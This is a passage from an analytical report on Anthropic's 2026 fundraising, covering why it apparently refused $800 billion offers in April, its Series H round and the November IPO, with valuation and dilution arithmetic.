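The valuation rose by 12.5% by the end of May if the $800 billion offers were pre-money, or by 20.6%, to $965 billion, if they were post-money.

Shareholders gained less than that on each share because Amazon and Google had bought $15 billion of stock at February's price in the meantime, which increased the number of shares by about 3.9%. The table accounts for those extra shares, on the assumption that the April bidders had not already done so.

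| What the $800 billion meant | Rise in valuation | Rise in price per share |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-money | 12.5% | about 8% |
| Post-money, including $30 billion of new money | 20.6% | about 12% |
| Post-money, including $65 billion of new money | 20.6% | about 18% |

In the first row, for example, the share count rises 3.9%, so a $900 billion valuation gives the same share price as $866 billion would have with the old count. That price is 8% higher than at $800 billion, which is a good return for six weeks but not a spectacular one for a company whose run-rate revenue grew by more than half in the same period.

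Anthropic could perhaps have sold its shares at a higher price. One market insider told Garfinkle that a group of ten money managers alone wanted $200 billion of shares, and guessed that total demand for the $30 billion to $50 billion on offer was as high as $1 trillion. Those numbers are unreliable, because investors who expect to receive only part of what they request tend to request more, and several funds may be counting on the same clients' money. Garfinkle also warned that the demand could be overstated. But a quarter of the $200 billion would have covered all the new money in Series H.

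The Next Web also noted that $900 billion was below the $1 trillion implied by secondary sales, although a company selling new shares usually gets more than the secondary price. Perhaps large professional investors refused to go higher. Or Anthropic may have left the price alone and used its bargaining power to get more money from investors it preferred. This second explanation fits the round's stable price and growing size rather well.

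Anthropic's choice of investors improved. Memory manufacturers may be able to help with scarce components, which a venture fund can't do. Quartz reported that three of the four lead investors had ties to OpenAI. Dragoneer had put nearly $3 billion into OpenAI the year before, Sequoia had backed it since 2021, and Altimeter's founder, Brad Gerstner, had championed it in public. Their support was good publicity for Anthropic, though any other benefit is hard to judge.

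Anthropic was also trying to control who bought its existing shares. In mid-May it warned about unauthorised sales and named eight firms, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stock Crackdown Jolts Buyers in Pre-IPO AI Startups* (2026). It did not allow special purpose vehicles, companies that pool investors' money to buy a block of shares, because it could not easily tell who the final owners were. Garfinkle found the enforcement uneven, since some of these vehicles already held Anthropic stock and the company soon took a few names off its list. Still, the warning lends some support to The Next Web's guess in April that Anthropic cared who owned it.

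The largest improvement may have been the size of the round, though the sums offered in April are unknown. If the offers came from a few venture firms with several billion dollars each to invest, accepting them would have raised much less than $50 billion, and Anthropic would soon have needed another round. By 29 April investors were discussing the full $50 billion. It is also unknown whether the other conditions improved.

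### What the round does to each explanation

Anthropic sold 6.7% of itself in the Series H six weeks later, which is strong evidence against the idea that it refused because it did not want to issue new shares. The round also weakens OraCore's suggestion that $800 billion was dangerously high, unless Anthropic's managers thought six weeks of growth had made an even higher valuation safe.

The hope of a better price is still a plausible reason for the refusal, since Anthropic did get more by waiting. But if price had been its main concern, it would probably have pushed harder in May, when buyers were plentiful and revenue was still climbing. The modest gain per share looks more like a welcome result of the delay than its purpose.

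The round fits the narrower form of the cash explanation, that Anthropic had enough cash to wait but not enough for the years ahead. Roytburg reported in May that the company expected to become cash-flow positive only by 2028, a target it had pushed back earlier in the year. Operations brought in cash in the first half of 2026, which was better than forecast, but managers who believed the forecast would have expected to need outside money for at least another year.

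The sequence best fits a decision to finish the supplier contracts before asking investors to compete. But it would look much the same if Anthropic had no plan, turned down the first offers because it was busy with Amazon and Google, and changed its mind when the bids passed $900 billion. Bloomberg's description of the talks on 29 April as "at a very early stage" slightly favours this second explanation, while the Financial Times report of a deliberate delay supports the first. A board paper or banker's mandate from before 14 April would help settle the question, but none has become public.

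## Whether the planned stock market listing explains the refusal

When the April offers were reported, investors had known for almost three weeks that Anthropic might go public in October. Some commentators concluded that it had refused new money to avoid complicating the IPO. A private share sale shortly before a listing can cause serious problems, but Anthropic went ahead with one six weeks later, when the planned listing was even closer.

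### What was known about the IPO in April

The first public sign of preparations came in December 2025. *Anthropic plows toward an IPO* (Nusca, 2025) relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had hired the law firm Wilson Sonsini to work on a listing that could come as soon as 2026. Anthropic told the newspaper it had not decided when "or even whether" to go public. The report was right about the law firm, whose lawyers appear on the cover of the S-1 that Anthropic filed almost eleven months later.

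Pau and Muppidi first reported a timetable in *Anthropic Discusses Going Public as Soon as the Fourth Quarter*, which the technology publication The Information published on 26 March 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Considers Fourth-Quarter IPO*. Bloomberg had its own story by that evening, US time. Bloomberg Law's *Claude AI Maker Anthropic Considers IPO as Soon as October* (2026) reported that Anthropic was considering a listing as early as October and was in early talks with banks about leading the sale. Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase and Morgan Stanley were the likely candidates to lead both Anthropic's listing and OpenAI's. The Information and Bloomberg both relied on unnamed sources.

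Pau and Muppidi also reported that bankers expected Anthropic to raise more than $60 billion in the IPO. Those bankers were competing for the work, so they had a reason to estimate high. Still, if they were roughly right, Anthropic could expect the IPO to bring in twice as much as Series G within about six months, which made it easier to turn down a private offer.

However, Anthropic could not count on money from the listing. In mid-April the company had not filed anything, its talks with banks were at an early stage, and the stock market could fall before October.

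### How a private round can get in the way of an IPO

A private round sets a price that people later compare with the IPO price. If Anthropic had raised money at $800 billion in April and listed at $700 billion in October, the new investors would have lost an eighth of their money on paper. The listing would have looked like a failure, even though the company was worth almost twice as much as in February. If it had listed at $1.2 trillion instead, they would have made 50% in six months, and existing shareholders would have asked why the company had sold shares so cheaply. Augment Pulse raised this sort of problem in April.

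Other companies also use Anthropic's private price in their accounts. Amazon used the Series G valuation to value its Anthropic stake at about $74 billion, as Nolan reported. *Anthropic's $2.5 Trillion IPO Dream* (Duprey, 2026) reports that after Series H, gains mostly from that stake helped lift Amazon's quarterly earnings to $5.75 a share, when analysts had expected $1.82. If Anthropic had then listed below its last private price, Amazon would have had to reverse part of the gain. Anthropic depends on Amazon for computing capacity and future financing, so it had some reason to avoid that.

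Investors who buy shortly before an IPO sometimes ask for protection in case the IPO price is lower than the price they paid. One form is a ratchet, a clause that gives them extra shares if that happens.

Suppose a company has 8 billion shares, including 300 million it has just sold to new investors for $30 billion. That price of $100 a share values the company at $800 billion. When it lists, public investors value it at only $640 billion, before counting any money raised in the IPO. Without a ratchet, each share is worth $80 and the new investors' shares are worth $24 billion.

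With a full ratchet, the new investors must end up with shares worth the $30 billion they paid. That leaves $610 billion for the other shareholders, who own 7.7 billion shares, so the price is $79.22 per share. The new investors need 379 million shares at that price, 79 million more than they bought. The company pays no cash, but its other shareholders lose $6 billion.

| Company's value at the IPO | New investors' stake without a ratchet | With a ratchet | Shares they hold with a ratchet | Cost to other shareholders |
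|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $37.5 billion | $37.5 billion | 300 million | nothing |
| $800 billion | $30 billion | $30 billion | 300 million | nothing |
| $640 billion | $24 billion | $30 billion | 379 million | $6 billion |
| $400 billion | $15 billion | $30 billion | 624 million | $15 billion |

A tougher ratchet guarantees a profit. If the guaranteed profit were 20%, these investors would have to receive $36 billion, and the other shareholders would lose $6 billion even if the company listed at the full $800 billion.

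No report mentions a ratchet in the April offers. For the rounds Anthropic completed, Forge's *Anthropic stock* lists preferred shares that convert into ordinary shares one for one and shows no ratchet. A summary table could leave out a conditional clause like a ratchet, but investors competing for a place in the round were in a poor position to demand one.

A new round also adds accounting work, because the company has to value and disclose the new securities, and the new price changes the value of its older convertible notes. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO*, reports that Anthropic recorded $8.8 billion for agreements to sell notes to Google and Amazon, on top of the $72.4 billion charge for the older notes. The accounting is a weak reason for refusing in April and accepting in May, because both months fall in the same quarter and Anthropic would have had to explain a large second-quarter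 charge to IPO investors either way.

### Why a company might raise money just before listing

The best argument for a late private round is that it lets a company postpone its IPO. A company running short of money has to list even in a bad market, at whatever price it can get.

Duprey reports that in November, Anthropic had about $70 billion of computing and infrastructure commitments due over the following 12 months. It held $131.7 billion in cash and investments at the end of June. Without Series H, it would have had about $67 billion, slightly less than those commitments, and would have relied on customers' payments to cover the gap and all its other costs. With Series H, it could have put off the listing until 2027 without much strain. It had also been arranging a credit line of more than $10 billion, according to a Bloomberg story in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

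A late round can also bring in investors who will buy again at the IPO. Forge lists Fidelity, Capital Group and Baillie Gifford among the investors in Series H, and all three run funds that mostly hold listed shares. By May they had a reason to study Anthropic closely, and the price they had paid could give other fund managers some reassurance. The amounts they bought in November are not public.

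The evidence is clearer for Anthropic's business partners. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Micron, all existing investors, bought more shares alongside the IPO in a private placement, a sale to selected buyers outside the public offering.

An IPO also offers benefits that a private round can't. Fiegerman (2026) points out in *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO after raising $65 billion* that it opens a company to the widest possible range of investors and makes it easier for employees and early backers to sell their shares. A company with Anthropic's computing bills could sensibly want both a private round and an IPO.

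### Four days from Series H to the draft filing

On 1 June, four days after it announced Series H, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1. This document needs audited accounts and a long description of the business and its risks, which take more than four days to prepare, so Anthropic must have been working on it while it negotiated with investors. If its managers had thought that private money would harm the listing, they probably would not have accepted $65 billion of it then.

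The dates make the explanation even harder to defend. On 14 April, the earliest IPO date under discussion, 1 October, was 170 days away. By 28 May it was only 126 days away. The problems of a late round get worse as the listing approaches, because the business has less time to grow enough to justify the private price. Quartz (2026) reported in July that the company was still aiming for October, so it had not postponed the IPO to allow more time.

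A weaker version of the explanation is still plausible. Anthropic may have wanted one last private round, as large as possible and close to the filing, and the April offers may have been too early or too small for that. If it had raised a few billion dollars in April and then needed more in June, it would have gone into the IPO with three different private prices in five months. A single round in late May gave it one recent price, and by then it could also show investors complete first-quarter accounts. The May round was also its last private one, as TechCrunch's sources had thought possible.

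The same dates fit other explanations just as well. Anthropic may have planned the round around the filing, or it may have filed after finishing the round. It was free to choose the date of each. The draft filing only gave it "the option to go public", in the announcement's words, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* calculated in June that the company could list as early as mid-August. A plan for one final round explains why Anthropic would not want several small ones, but it doesn't explain why mid-April was too early and late May was not. The unfinished contracts with Amazon and Google explain the timing better.

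The listing probably influenced the round in other ways. It gave Anthropic a rough deadline for raising private money and a reason to be careful about who bought the shares.

### From $2 trillion to $83 a share

The listing took longer than planned. Anthropic (2026) made its S-1 public on 26 October without giving a price or a number of shares. People familiar with the plans told The Wall Street Journal that the sale might value Anthropic at between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion and bring in at least $100 billion, as Dina relayed. Anthropic began its roadshow, the meetings where a company presents itself to investors before an IPO, on 10 November.

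In between, technology shares fell sharply. On 5 November, companies listed on Nasdaq lost about $2.5 trillion in market value. According to Duprey, three large prospective investors told The Wall Street Journal that even $1.5 trillion was probably too high, and one prospective investor thought Anthropic might be worth $1 trillion. As potential buyers, they had an interest in talking the price down. But they also had a serious concern about how much computing Anthropic had promised to pay for, and its revenue growth had slowed.

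On 10 November Anthropic proposed to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. Inquisitr's *Anthropic targets up to $1.4 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that the night before, banks sent out terms for about 867 million shares at up to $80 each, then withdrew them. This suggests that Anthropic or its banks were still arguing about the price hours before the filing.

Demand was stronger than the lower range implied. On 18 November Anthropic (2026) set the price at $83, above the top of the range, and increased the offering to 980 million shares. The market was nervous at the time, and Scripps News mentions worries about an AI bubble and the recent ouster of Nvidia's chief executive.

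Anthropic itself sold 956,351,354 of those shares, and existing shareholders sold the rest. Its proceeds, before fees and any extra allotment, were therefore

956,351,354 × $83 = $79.4 billion

CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) puts the offering at $81.3 billion, including about $2 billion for the selling shareholders. The banks then used their right to buy another 147 million shares from the company. When the sale closed on 20 November, Anthropic (2026) put its own proceeds at $91.6 billion. The private placement added $26 billion at the same share price. The company therefore received $117.6 billion before fees, almost twice what the bankers had predicted in March.

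| Date in November 2026 | Share price | Valuation, counting all potential shares |
|---|---|---|
| 10 November, proposed range | $70 to $78 | up to $1.4 trillion |
| 18 November, IPO price | $83 | $1.5 trillion |
| 19 November, first trade | $111.50 | about $2 trillion |
| 19 November, close | just over $97 | about $1.75 trillion |
| 20 November, close | $88.91 | $1.6 trillion |

*Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) gives the first-day close, and *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (Dina, 2026) gives the opening price and Friday's figures. The two valuations for 19 November and the $1.5 trillion figure are all based on about 18 billion shares.

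Anthropic was briefly worth $2 trillion on the first morning, the價 figure investors had talked about in October. Anyone who bought at that price had lost 20% by Friday's close. The Nasdaq fell 10% that week, its worst since early 2020, so the fall in Anthropic's shares reflected the market as much as the company. The shares still ended the week 7% above the IPO price.

Other reports give lower valuations for the same prices. *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) appears to count only existing shares, while the $1.5 trillion figure also includes employees' stock options and awards. Private valuations usually include those too, so $1.5 trillion is the better figure to compare with $800 billion.

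### What an April shareholder gained by November

If the $800 billion was a pre-money figure, Anthropic's valuation rose by 87.5% from the April offers to the IPO. Existing shareholders gained less than that, because part of the increase was money that new investors had put into the company in return for shares.

Take someone who owned 1% of Anthropic in mid-April, worth $8 billion at the price on offer.

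| | Share of the company |
|---|---|
| Mid-April | 1% |
| After Amazon and Google bought $15 billion of shares | 0.96% |
| After Series H | 0.90% |
| After the IPO and private placement | 0.83% |

At $1.5 trillion, the remaining 0.83% was worth about $12.4 billion, a gain of 55%. That is excellent for seven months but well below 87.5%.

The gain is nearly the same when measured by share price. According to Forge, investors paid $259.14 a share in Series G and $589.01 in Series H. That is a rise of 127%, while the post-money valuation rose by 154%. Neither price is directly comparable with the $83 IPO price, because Anthropic seems to have split its shares in the meantime, replacing each old share with several new ones. The share counts fit a ten-for-one split, although no report confirms the ratio. If that ratio is right, the Series H price was equivalent to $58.90 per new share and an $800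 billion pre-money offer in April to about $54.60, so the gain from April to the IPO was 52%. This is slightly lower than 55%, probably because Anthropic also issued shares to employees. If the $800 billion was a post-money figure, the April price was lower and the gain could have been as much as 66%.

### Why the IPO price does not prove the refusal right

Anthropic sold 6.7% of itself in May, before the IPO, for only about 8% to 18% more per share than the April bidders had offered. If it had sold that stake in April instead, its shareholders would still have owned the rest of the company when it listed, and they would have gained nearly all of the later rise. The $1.5 trillion IPO valuation therefore doesn't show that refusing $800 billion was wise.

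The November IPO price is a poor test of the April decision, because by the same test Series H, in May, was an expensive mistake. Its investors were about 40% ahead at the IPO, less than six months after they bought, and the round was much larger than anything known to have been on offer in April. Few people would call Series H a mistake, because Anthropic got $65 billion when it wanted to order computing capacity, and it could not know what the shares would fetch in November.

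The November price also depended a lot on luck. If the investor who thought Anthropic was worth $1 trillion had been right, and the company had sold the same proportion of its shares at that valuation, the April shareholder's 0.83% would have been worth about $8.3 billion. That would have been a gain of 3% in seven months, even though the decision in April would have been the same. SpaceX listed in June at $135 a share and had fallen to $118.24 by 23 July, The Information reported. Anthropic could easily have had a similar start.

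It is fair to judge Anthropic's managers by what they could know in mid-April. Revenue was growing fast and the company had plenty of cash, so they had good reason to wait a few weeks, and that reason would have been just as good if the IPO had later failed.
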